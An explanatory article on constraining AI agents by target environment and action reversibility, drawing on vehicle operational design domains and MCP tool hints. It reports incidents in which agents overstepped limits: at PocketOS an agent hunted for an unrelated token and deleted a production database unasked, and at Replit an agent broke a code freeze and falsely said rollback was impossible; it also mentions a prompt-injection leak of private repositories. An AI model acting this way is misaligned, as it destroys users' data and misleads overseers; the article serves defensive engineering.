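# Production, staging and sandbox environments as limits on where AI agents may act

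## What a target environment is, and how it resembles road class

An AI agent's target environment is the system its actions affect, which may differ from the machine the agent runs on. An agent on a programmer's laptop can change a file on that laptop, a test database in the same office or the order records of a shop on another continent. The command may be identical in each place, but the harm from a mistaken one ranges from nothing to the loss of a company's records. Engineers can therefore limit a deployment by stating which kinds of system the agent may change and keeping it away from the rest. Makers of automated vehicles similarly state the kinds of road on which a vehicle may drive itself.

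### Agents, tool calls and credentials

The word "agent" has no standard definition. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) uses it to mean a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that can use tools. At each step the model either replies in text or makes a tool call, which asks another program to do something, such as run a command, query a database or send a message. The model chooses the tool and supplies the details, such as the name of the table to delete. Surrounding software carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next step. An agent fixing a fault in a program may edit a file, run the tests, read the error and edit again, with no person involved between steps.

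Agents differ widely in the tools they have. The same paper contrasts general-purpose agents, some of which can observe a screen and control the mouse and keyboard, with an airline's customer support agent, which can look up tickets and issue refunds but cannot browse the internet or run arbitrary code.

Most systems of any value accept a call only with a credential (a password, key or token) that identifies the caller and determines what the caller may do. The system usually has no information about the task behind the call, so a key that permits deletion works for a database administrator and also for an agent asked to correct a spelling mistake. An agent's reach is therefore every system it could change with the credentials and network access available to it, whatever its task.

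### Development, sandbox, staging and production

Software teams keep several environments so that a bad change fails where it does little harm, before it reaches a customer. A development environment, often a single workstation, is where a programmer writes a change and first runs it. A sandbox is an isolated, disposable environment for experiments that people never intend to release. Staging is a copy of the live system where a team tests its installation scripts and upgrades and measures how the software behaves under load. Production is the live system, on which real users, data or money depend.

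Breaking some environments does more harm than breaking others, though their names are only a rough guide to how much. AWS's *Example worksheet*, a planning aid from Amazon's cloud computing business, rates the tolerance for a long outage as high in a sandbox, low to medium in development, low in test and extremely low in production. Even a broken development environment can leave a whole team idle. AWS's *Use multiple environments* advises customers to tighten controls as environments get closer to production.

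Teams also use the names loosely. One company uses "test" for what another calls "staging", and a staging server sometimes connects to live services or even to the production database. An agent that deletes records from the production database through a staging server has acted on production.

The shop agent, an invented example, is a coding agent at an online shop with five targets: a container (an isolated, throwaway workspace) where it edits and runs code, a staging database, the live order database, a payment account, and the system that sends email to customers. The container is a sandbox. The last three targets are production environments, though they have little else in common.

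### The operational design domain

Vehicle engineers use the term operational design domain, or ODD, for the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". This is the usual definition, and it comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2018), a vocabulary of driving automation. These conditions include environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics. One of SAE's examples is a feature that operates only on fully access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks.

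A domain belongs to a driving feature, so a car with several features can have several domains. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, which SAE issued jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 2021, describes a freeway feature that relies on a person to take over when it fails and a city-centre feature that handles its own failures. SAE calls the pairing of a level of automation with a domain a "usage specification". Similarly, the shop agent might act alone in its container, work in staging under review, and access the live order database only after a person consents.

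Road type enters the domain as one attribute among many. ISO (2023), in its standard 34503, sorts the attributes into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other traffic, and places the type of drivable area under scenery. Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, a British specification that informed the ISO standard, lists the types: motorways, radial roads, distributor roads, minor roads, slip roads, parking and shared space. Each road type has its own speed limits. In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) the attribute becomes a function of time and position,

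I(t, x, y) ∈ {motorway, regional, rural},

so that any point on the map at any moment has exactly one road type. The counterpart for an agent would take a time and a resource, such as a database or an email account, and return sandbox, staging or production.

Two published domains show how differently makers can fill in the entry. Drive Pilot drove the car while the person at the wheel stayed ready to take over. Mercedes-Benz (2023) confined it to fully access-controlled highways, which are divided roads with at least two lanes each way and ramps in place of intersections. Drivers could not switch it on anywhere else. The car located itself by two independent methods, using corrected satellite positioning and comparing nearby signs, poles and guardrails with those on a stored map. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (2023) allowed the feature on highways in daylight at up to 40 miles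 per hour and excluded city and county streets. WardsAuto reported that Mercedes-Benz has since left Drive Pilot out of the 2026 S-Class.

Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covers driverless operation in California on freeways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at every speed limit and at all hours. The main remaining limits are a map boundary and a ban on driverless operation when snow or ice widely covers the roadway. California's legal definition of an operational design domain names roadway type as a constraint, and Waymo lists the types even though it excludes none. Stating that every type is included is still useful, because a regulator can then ask for evidence to support the claim. An operator who gives an AI agent access to production could likewise be required to state that access explicitly and provide evidence to justify it.

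Khlaaf (2023) extends the concept beyond vehicles in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, arguing that nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable use and that assessors should first specify the conditions in which it will operate. Khlaaf's baseline categories are application, users, vector (the surface through which a hazard arises), protected characteristics and assets. The assets include data and money, but no category records whether the data is live or a copy. Khlaaf invites additions, and the target environment seems an obvious one for agents that can delete things.

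*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives agents built on language models an operational layer with its own ODD. That domain is limited by what is legitimate as well as by what the agent is able to do. For example, a robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor at hours when hospital policy forbids it. Software agents constantly face the same gap, because a working credential lets an agent act on a system whether or not anyone intended it to.

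### What an error costs

Target environment and road class both describe the surroundings, not the skill of the agent or driver. A swerve that might scrape a wheel in an empty car park may kill someone on a motorway. Similarly, if the shop agent deletes a table in staging, the team can rebuild it within hours, but deleting the table of live orders may stop the shop from trading. A better model makes mistakes rarer but does not reduce the harm from those that still happen.

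The seriousness of a mistake depends on reversibility and criticality. Reversibility is how fully an authorized person can restore the state that existed before an action. Criticality is how much harm follows if a system is damaged, unavailable or wrong. Less critical environments, such as sandboxes, are often easier to restore, so it is easy to conflate the two as a single quantity called risk.

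The shop agent's targets show that how critical a target is does not determine whether a mistake there can be undone. The live order database is highly critical, because the shop cannot sell anything without it. But if the team takes hourly backups, has practised restoring them and stores them where the agent's credentials do not work, the shop can recover from a deletion with the loss of some trading time, up to an hour of orders and little else. Hardly anything depends on an email to one customer, but if the agent sends it with the wrong first name, nobody can recall it.

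The two cases call for different precautions. Backups make the database easier to restore, though no less important, and they don't help with the email. A pause before sending would give time to correct the email, but it might be more trouble than a misspelt name deserves. The label "production" covers both systems. It is a fair but not conclusive guide to criticality, and a poor guide to reversibility because that varies between actions within the same system. Reversibility therefore needs its own classes.

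### Where the comparison fails

Road class affects how hard it is to drive as well as how much harm a crash does. Motorway traffic is fast, but Khastgir describes motorways as having no pedestrians or non-motorised vehicles, and Drive Pilot's highways had no intersections either. Expected harm is the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do, so a maker may accept a road with more severe crashes because errors on it are less likely. Agents get little of this benefit in production. Deleting a table takes the same command in staging and in production, and production is if anything harder to work in, since live data tends to contain odd records that a staging copy lacks. The comparison therefore supports limits based on how much harm an error could do, but it gives no reason to expect an agent to make fewer mistakes in production, as a car might on a motorway.

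A vehicle is also in one place at a time, so it has only one current operational domain, ISO's term for the conditions in its immediate vicinity. An agent can act in several environments during a single task. The shop agent, asked to find out why a discount code fails, might edit code in its container, change the staging database, read a live order to reproduce the fault and issue a refund to the customer who complained, all within a few minutes. A limit therefore has to apply to each tool call, and saying that the agent "runs in a sandbox" describes only the machine it runs on.

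Cars approach the edge of their domain gradually, which leaves time for a handover or a safe stop. Under SAE's scheme, a system that relies on a human fallback must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after it asks the person to take over. University of York guidance requires the vehicle to detect that its operating conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, either by handing over control or by reaching a condition of minimal risk, such as a stop on the shoulder. An agent can move from staging to production in a single call that carries a different credential, much as happened in the deletion of live data at the software company PocketOS, so any check has to come before the call. Stopping is also a less reliable safe state for an agent, because one that halts halfway through reorganising a database may leave it in a worse condition than if it had finished or never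 started.

ISO's standard separates the design domain from the target operational domain, meaning the real-world conditions in which operators will expect the vehicle to work. It calls for risk mitigation wherever the target domain is larger. For an agent, the corresponding gap is between the systems its operator intends it to change and the systems it can reach. That gap can be very wide without anyone choosing it, because people issue credentials for convenience and forget them.

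Environments can also swap classes within a day, which roads do not do. Some teams keep two servers, one live and one for staging. They install each new release on the staging server and then redirect customers to it, so that staging becomes production and production becomes staging. A record of which server is live can therefore become dangerously wrong within hours.

The last difference favours the agent's operators. A software team can copy a database and restore it to an earlier state, which nobody can do with a motorway and its traffic. The team can let the agent work on a recent copy, inspect what it did, discard the copy and repeat the test. It can also back up the live system before allowing any change. This works only for state that the team controls. A copy of the order database doesn't reproduce how customers behave, and restoring the shop's records won't retrieve an email from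 someone's inbox or bring back money that has reached another bank.

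## Finding every system the agent can reach

To keep an agent out of production, its operator first has to know which production systems it can already change. That depends on the agent's credentials and network access rather than its task, and a coding agent usually has the same credentials and network access as the person who started it. According to *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026), an agent on a personal laptop has the user's access permissions and could find and use the user's secrets and logins. An inventory of the systems the agent can reach includes every system it could get into this way.

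### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Crane, posted on X the next day.

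According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it encountered a credential mismatch. Without being asked to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It searched for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent then sent a single command, containing the token and the volume's identifier, to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give Railway instructions. Railway's system deleted the volume without requiring confirmation, erasing the production database and its backups. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds and the newest backup he could still restore was three months old.

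Crane wrote that people arrived at rental counters on Saturday morning to collect cars and the staff had no record of who they were. He spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

When Crane asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. This is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model composes such an explanation afterward and it may not match what led to the call. But the mistake is easy to make, because the identifier in the command is a string of letters and digits that does not name an environment. In July 2026, another agent mistook a live database for a test one, causing a loss reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026).

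Crane criticised Cursor because its written rules against destructive commands had not stopped the agent, but he thought Railway's failures were arguably worse. Railway's API deleted live data without confirmation, and the company stored a volume's backups in the volume itself. He wrote that its tokens were "effectively root", meaning that nobody could restrict a token to particular operations, environments or resources. He also objected that Railway was urging customers to connect agents to its platform through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that agents use to find and call external tools.

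Abdelwahab replied for Railway in a post on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirmed that the agent had found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, but disputed the claim about tokens. Customers could already limit a token to one workspace or one project, and a project token to one environment. Crane's token covered his whole account, the broadest scope available. Abdelwahab conceded that the token creation process did not make the choice of scope obvious.

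They each seem partly right. Apart from a scheme for third-party applications, Abdelwahab's list includes no token limited to one kind of operation, such as editing domains. A token for managing the live site's domains would presumably have to cover production, so an environment limit alone might not have saved the volume.

Railway also gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through the web dashboard, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. Another customer lost a volume on 13 April, and in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. On 1 May, Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that deletions through the API now had the same delay.

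Crane reported on Sunday that PocketOS had recovered its data. In *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Leib (2026) quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Railway kept separate disaster backups off site. Crane had believed the volume's own backups were gone, but Abdelwahab said the deletion had only made them look unavailable. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token and an old API route that lacked the delay. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

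Crane is the only source for the staging task, the credential mismatch, the token's original purpose and the agent's explanation. Railway confirms the call, the token's scope and the recovery, which is enough to show that an agent can reach production through a credential unrelated to its task.

### The Replit deletion

Nine months earlier, an agent had reached live data without having to look for a credential. Replit, where people build applications by describing them to an agent, at the time gave each application a single database for both development and live use. Jason Lemkin, who was building an application for SaaStr, his community for software founders, had not realised this. In July 2025, after nine days of work, the agent deleted the database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

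Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. The freeze existed only as instructions to the agent. SaaStr counted eleven warnings in capital letters and wrote that Replit's design offered no way to enforce a freeze. Fortune (2025) reported that, when questioned, the agent admitted running unauthorized commands and said it had panicked at empty query results. It also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he recovered the data anyway.

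Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a post of 20 July that NDTV reproduced, and said the company had started separating development and production databases automatically. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported soon afterwards that this separation was in beta. Replit now lets the agent edit the development database but not the production one. For most applications, the agent can read live data through a replica, a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date.

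Other paths to production data remained after Replit separated the development and production databases. When a user publishes an application, Replit applies the structural changes made in development, such as a deleted column, to the production database. It flags any change that could remove data and waits for the user's approval before applying it. The separation does not cover a second database that a user has connected by hand. Until June 2026, an application copied under Replit's older system could also share a database with the original application, including its published version.

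### Access that has not yet done harm

Neither company found out how much its agent could reach until the data was gone. Other teams are equally exposed but have had no loss that would reveal it. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026), a position paper from the vendor Bluebear Security, describes an anonymised team of three developers who had turned off per-command approval because the prompts interrupted their work. Their development environments also held credentials that could reach production databases. During debugging, two of the team's agents issued commands that deleted tables in production. The developers had recently created both tables as scratch space, so the company lost nothing and recorded no incident. But no control would have stopped the same command from deleting a critical table.

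Nobody knows how often such access leads to damage. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* has the largest count, with 188 cases in which AI agents did harm with no attacker involved. Cyera is a security vendor that sells products for controlling agents, so it has an interest in a large number. The cases also can't be turned into a rate, because nobody has counted the agents with similar access that did no harm.

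### Taking the inventory

An inventory of the systems an agent can reach begins with its credentials. Agents often have what *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) calls ambient authority, meaning that they inherit every privilege of the process that runs them. The usual places to look for credentials are environment variables (named values that a program receives when it starts) and configuration files such as `.env` and `.aws/credentials`. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) adds SSH keys, GitHub tokens, cloud command-line profiles and package-publishing tokens. The inventory should also include inherited sessions, because a browser or command-line tool that someone logged into last week may still work without a password.

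MCP server configuration files need the same attention. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers in which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and a survey of public GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them valid. People also paste passwords into chats and tickets. The security vendor GitGuardian traces about 28% of the incidents it studied to collaboration and productivity tools, so an agent that can read the team's messages may find keys there.

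Many developers would probably underestimate how many systems an agent on their machine can reach. In 2025, according to Ganesan, malicious versions of the programming package Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, or about two from each. The malicious code used AI tools already installed on those machines to help find them. An agent that lacks a permission can search the disk for credentials in much the same way, as the one at PocketOS did.

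Running the agent in a container does not necessarily reduce the number of systems it can reach. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a containerised coding agent with API keys in its environment variables, a connection to internal services and write access to a shared file system. Every shell command the agent runs inherits those keys, so the team should take the inventory from inside the agent's own process. A person's terminal may show different values. On Replit, for example, the variable `DATABASE_URL` points to the development database in the agent's sessions and to the production database in the published application. The inventory should record each secret's name and location but not its value, so that nobody can get keys from the inventory.

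For each credential, the team then records everything the issuing system allows it to do, which may be far more than its creator intended. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), an agent with a classic GitHub token that carries the "repo" scope can use about 40 tools, 16 of them able to write, in every repository the user can access. Ganesan describes a 2025 incident that a token this broad made possible. Someone planted instructions in a message on a public repository, and an agent that read them copied material from the user's private repositories into public view.

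Some credentials cannot be limited to the access an agent needs. Datta (2026) explains in *Railway's security incident* that a connection string for the database service Prisma Postgres lets its holder read and write the whole database, because Prisma offers no way to restrict it to certain tables or to reading. Creating a new string also does not disable the old one, so a replaced credential stays in the inventory until someone revokes it.

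A list of the agent's approved tools can't replace this step. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server partly because he says its fixed set of tools makes it impossible "for an agent to go rogue". That can be true only for calls that go through the server. The agent at PocketOS called the API directly, and any agent with a shell and a token on disk could do the same. *AuthorityLens* (2026) makes the general point that a request may require approval while the same result remains reachable by another route.

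An agent can also change systems for which it has no credential. If two servers share a volume, a file deleted on one disappears from the other. A webhook automatically sends a message from one system to another when something happens, so changing a database row in staging can trigger a real shipment. Outgoing email can carry a mistake to people outside the company. Deployment is an especially easy path to miss, because many teams automatically deploy any code pushed to a particular branch. Railway lets administrators mark an environment as restricted, which hides its settings and logs from other members, but Abdelwahab notes that those members can still deploy to it by pushing code. An agent with write access only to a repository may therefore be able to replace the program running in production.

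Each system found this way may hold credentials of its own, so the search has to repeat. If R₀ is the set of systems that the agent can change directly, each further round adds whatever it can change from the systems already found:

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ {systems that the agent can change by way of a system in Rₙ}

The search ends when a round adds no new systems. It should also cover any helper agents the agent starts, since *AuthorityLens* found that such agents can replicate the authority of the agent that started them.

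The team then tests each path with a harmless call from the agent's own process. Replit provides a ready-made prompt for testing database access. The agent lists the names of any added database connections, then runs a read-only query that shows the production database's tables and the five newest rows of the main table. The user can compare the results with the live application. To test a mail key, the team sends a message to an inbox it owns. If a system should be out of reach, the team tries to connect to it and checks that the attempt fails. Keycard's *Agent Baseline* describes an exercise in which the agent was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, although its runtime could reach the public internet. A single request to an outside address would have revealed the error.

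A successful read proves that the agent can reach the system but not that it can write to it, so the team still has to check the key's permissions with its issuer. A failed read doesn't rule out access, because some keys permit sending or writing without reading. Nobody should test delete access by deleting something in production. Even Replit's query may expose customers' details to the model, since it returns the five newest rows.

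An inventory goes out of date when anyone adds a tool, a key or a connection. Docker's *A new security baseline for enterprise agentic adoption* describes Agent Baseline, a draft set of 35 controls with six outcomes. The first outcome includes an accurate record of each agent's components, dependencies and effective access. Salomon and colleagues recommend that a team close a problem of this kind only after re-testing every affected configuration. A period without incidents is not enough, because an agent with the same access can issue a different command in its next task.

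### The highest class within reach

The inventory yields a single environment class for the agent by a simple rule: the agent's class is the highest class within its reach. With the classes in the order sandbox < development < staging < production,

class(agent) = max {class(s) : s ∈ R},

where R is the completed set of systems. An agent with forty paths into sandboxes and one into production is a production agent, and its operator should give it the controls and scrutiny that production calls for. A car that its owner means to drive only around a car park needs the same treatment if the gate to the motorway stands open.

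The rule will probably classify almost every agent on a developer's laptop as a production agent, and in many cases the classification will be correct. The team can usually lower the class easily by removing a key or running the agent under an account that lacks it. The rule also ignores likelihood, which is a more serious objection than the number of agents it classifies as production. An agent asked to repair the live database is more likely to damage it than one working in staging with a forgotten token somewhere on the disk, so a team with limited time might reasonably deal with the first agent before the second. But the rule limits how much harm an error can do, and a forgotten token permits as much harm as one supplied on purpose. Likelihood is also hard to judge in advance. Crane, for example, would presumably have thought it very unlikely that an agent would repair a staging credential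 by deleting a volume.

Reach covers only what the agent can change, so a read-only replica of production does not raise the agent's class, although it may expose private data. A block reduces reach if something outside the agent enforces it. Salomon and colleagues similarly hold that a reliable block removes an effect from the agent's "effective authority", their term for what it can actually cause. An instruction does not reduce reach, as the eleven warnings at SaaStr showed. An approval gate, which holds an action until a person consents, leaves the system within reach but adds a condition. If the team cannot tell where a path leads, it should assign the path the highest class it might have until someone has tested it. Once the inventory shows what the agent can reach, the main ways to reduce that reach or the possible damage are scoped credentials and separately stored backups.

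### The shop agent's inventory

Suppose a shop's team asks its AI agent to repair the order confirmation page in staging. The team withholds the password to the live order database and records the deployment as staging. The agent can log in to the staging server to install its changes. The team then lists every system the agent can reach.

| Path | Where the team finds it | What it permits | Harmless call | Class |
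|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The agent's workspace | Editing and running code | List the files | Sandbox |
| Staging database | Password in an environment variable | Reading and writing every table | List the tables | Staging |
| Payment account | Test key on the staging server | Simulated refunds only | Ask whether the key is in test mode | Staging |
| Customer email | Live mail key on the staging server | Sending to any address in the shop's name | Send to an inbox the team owns | Production |
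| Live order database | No credential found, and the firewall refuses the connection | Nothing | Try to connect from the container and the staging server | Out of reach |

Months earlier, a programmer had copied the live mail key to the staging server to check that messages arrived, and left it there. The staging database is a copy of the live one, so it holds real customers' addresses. If the agent tests its repair by reprocessing a thousand old orders, customers will receive confirmations for things they bought last year. The rule therefore makes this a production agent, although you wouldn't guess that from its task or the credentials the team chose to give it.

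The team can replace the key on the staging server with one that diverts every message to a test inbox. The agent may already have read or copied the live key, so the team also issues a new key for the live shop and revokes the old one. The team then sends a message from staging to an outside address it controls. The agent's class falls to staging if the message lands in the test inbox, the old key no longer works, and a repeated search finds no other path to production.

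## Grading whether an action can be undone

Most systems permit some actions that are easy to undo and others that are not, so an operator can't tell from an agent's environment class which mistakes are permanent. Each action therefore needs its own reversibility grade. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five grades, called reversibility classes, and test them on real tools.

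### The five classes

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Act alone | Read an order |
| R1, restorable | The agent puts back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify someone | Edit a file that has a saved copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or draw on a budget approved in advance | Charge a card twice, then refund one charge |
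| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Delete orders that only an administrator can restore |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works | Never act alone | Email a customer |

R3 also covers changes to access rights, credentials, the availability of a service and the physical world. The agent may not take an R4 action on its own initiative, but a person may still authorize it.

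Waghmare and Sufi do not accept the mere existence of a refund or delete command as evidence that an action is compensable (R2). Refunding a duplicate charge usually costs the shop a small fee. But if the charge emptied the customer's bank account and a rent payment failed, the refund would not make up for the harm, and the charge would belong in a higher class.

A class assumes that the call does what was requested, so it doesn't account for faults in the tool. It also depends on who makes the call, since an administrator may be able to reverse something that the agent cannot. A call with several effects takes the highest class among them, and an unclassified call counts as R4. The details of a call can lower its class only if they match a narrow, safe form described in a written rule. Starting with SELECT, the usual keyword for reading data, isn't enough to lower a database query's class,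 because the query can still call functions that change data.

The classes measure recovery and not severity, so criticality needs a separate grade.

### What exact restoration requires

R1 is the only class in which an agent may change something without asking. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for it:

1. The earlier state is on record in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
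2. The agent already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log of every change may meet the first requirement and neither of the others.

By these requirements, the PocketOS deletion was at least R3. Railway's off-site backups held the earlier state, but only Railway's staff could restore it, so the deletion does not count as restorable even if the recovery was quick. The loss had also already affected people outside the company.

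The second requirement conflicts with the ordinary advice to keep backups where the agent's credentials do not work, so that the agent cannot delete them. The agent then cannot restore from them either, and a deletion falls into R3. A credential that permits restoring but not deleting backups would ease the conflict. Where no such credential exists, the protected backup is usually the better choice. The team has to wait for an administrator to restore it, but a mistake that deletes the data may also delete any backup the agent can reach.

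An operator can also move an action into R1 by saving the existing state just before the agent acts, a step Waghmare and Sufi call capture. The operator declares what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. The agent may proceed only once the save is confirmed, and if the save fails, the action returns to its original class. A saved copy of a private file cannot lower the class of a payment, a change of access rights or a disclosure. The software they released checks only the declaration and the confirmation. The operator still has to make the copy, look for side effects and handle changes other people make in the meantime.

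The third requirement is hard to apply, because almost any change might send someone a notice. Waghmare and Sufi assign R4 to a message that the agent means to send to outsiders, even if the agent can delete the stored copy. If a notice is only a side effect of another change, such as the automatic email that follows a rescheduled meeting, they grade the change and ignore the notice. They concede that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

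### Restores that erase later work

Waghmare and Sufi then tested recovery procedures on files, code repositories, databases and browser forms they had made for the purpose. In the file test, the agent edited a file and, in some cases, a colleague edited it afterward. They compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit: restoring a saved copy of the whole file, restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, and a three-way merge, which tries to remove the agent's change and keep everyone else's.

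| After the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and keeps the colleague's work | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and keeps the colleague's work | Stops and keeps the colleague's work |

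Each result was the same for all four versions of the file, which differed in character set and line endings. When no saved copy was available, the edit's grade went back to R4 and the edit did not go ahead.

The next tests used Git, which records a project's history as a series of saved changes called commits. Waghmare and Sufi had provisionally given the tool that makes commits a rating of R1, because a command called a soft reset undoes the latest commit. The reset worked for an ordinary commit. While a merge of two lines of work was pending, it restored the files but lost Git's markers for the merge. If a contributor had made a commit after the agent's, the reset undid the contributor's commit instead of the agent's, although the contributor's file stayed on disk. Checking that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this.

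SQLite, a small database engine, gave similar results. Creating a table and then dropping it returned the database to its earlier state, unless the table numbered its rows automatically. In that case an empty internal table remained, which is why the registry rates the tool R2. If someone added a row before the drop, the row disappeared with the table. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a team that checked the restore by comparing the two states would have missed the lost row.

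Another SQLite tool, which changes existing data, commits each change before it returns, so a later ROLLBACK command can't undo it. Saving the old value beforehand allowed a reverse update to restore it, but only if nobody had changed that row since.

The browser tests examined what happens to an unsent draft when an agent closes a tab.

| Where the page keeps the draft | Chromium 158, tab reopened | Firefox 160, tab reopened | Safari 18.5, tab reopened |
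|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, not saved | Full text | Full text | Empty |
| Plain text box, saved locally at every change | Full text | Full text | Full text |
| Plain text box, only the first edit saved | Full text | Full text | First edit only |
| Rich text editor, not saved | Empty | Empty | Empty |

In all three browsers, opening the page again from its address restored only what the page had saved locally. Waghmare and Sufi operated Safari through its desktop menus and the other two by automation, so the difference in results may not be due entirely to the browsers. But the table still shows that "close tab" has no single correct class.

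Waghmare and Sufi ran a small number of tests, chosen to probe particular claims about recovery, so the results don't measure how often restores fail in practice. They also made the edits one after another, so they didn't test what happens when a colleague saves a file during a restore. The few counterexamples still show that an undo command doesn't by itself justify letting an agent act alone. A team that tests its restores should check both that the mistake is gone and that later work survives.

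### One deletion on the shop agent's targets

Suppose the shop agent is asked to remove a made-up customer left over from testing, but it confuses two numbers and deletes all the data on customer 4127, a real customer. The table grades that deletion by whether it can be undone on each of its five targets, assuming the agent has write access to all of them.

| Target | What disappears | What recovery takes | Class |
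|---|---|---|---|
| Container | A sample file about the customer | The agent fetches the file again from the code repository | R1 |
| Staging database | The customer's rows in the copy | The agent reloads last night's copy, which takes an hour | R2 |
| Live order database | The customer's details and orders | An administrator restores the rows from an hourly backup | R3 |
| Payment account | The customer's saved card | The customer enters the card again | R3 |
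| Customer email | The shop's copies of its messages to the customer | The agent moves them back from the trash folder | R1 |

The command is the same in every row, but the class differs because the targets differ in their records of the earlier state, their rules about who may restore it, and the outsiders involved.

In the email row, the deletion removes only the shop's copies, which the agent can restore. Sending those messages was R4, and deleting the shop's copies does not remove the ones in the customer's inbox.

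The grades also depend on circumstances that can change within the hour. The last backup won't include any order the customer has placed since it was made. Staff might reconstruct the order from payment records, as PocketOS's customers did with their bookings, but if they can't, the deletion is R4. Deleting the container file is also R4 if nobody had saved it to the repository. In staging, reloading last night's copy would erase whatever colleagues had entered that day, so the deletion is R2 only if the team accepts that loss.

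Capture could lower the deletion from the live order database to R1 if the agent saved the customer's rows, confirmed the save and held a credential to write them back. The deletion would stay at R1 only until an outsider acted on the missing rows, for instance if the warehouse failed to pack an order it could no longer see.

Whether an action can be undone can even depend on the route to the target. Before Railway extended its 48-hour undo window to the API, a volume deletion made through the dashboard could be undone within that window if nobody outside had noticed the loss. Undoing the same deletion made through the API required Railway's help.

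### What MCP hints can express

Many tools already carry a rough description of their effects. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server is a program that offers tools to an agent, and its maker can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. The MCP schema defines the hints as follows.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
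| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates, and not only add things | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same details has no additional effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | True |

The destructive and idempotent hints apply only to tools that are not read-only. By default, a tool with no hints is treated as one that may change things, destroy data and contact the outside world. Clients, the programs that connect an agent to servers, most often use the hints to decide when to ask for confirmation. According to a review by the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, many servers omit the hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults.

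A hint can also be false, since a server can describe a tool as read-only and delete files with it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, therefore requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. While the project was designing the hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked what use a client could make of a hint it could not trust. The project now advises using hints to inform users and policies, and relying on network controls or sandboxing for anything that needs a guarantee.

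Even accurate hints don't show whether an action can be undone. The destructive hint only distinguishes removing from adding. Emailing a customer destroys nothing but can't be undone, while overwriting a file that has a full version history is destructive but easy to reverse. The idempotent hint doesn't help either, because deleting an order twice has the same effect as deleting it once, whether or not the order can be restored.

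The hints are four yes-or-no values, so they cannot show that an action is compensable. To do that, a server would have to name the later action that offsets it, such as a refund, along with its cost, its deadline and who may carry it out. When Waghmare and Sufi translate hints into their classes, a read-only tool becomes R0 and any other open-world tool becomes R4. The remaining closed-world tools become R3 if they are destructive and R1 if they are not, so no combination of hints yields R2.

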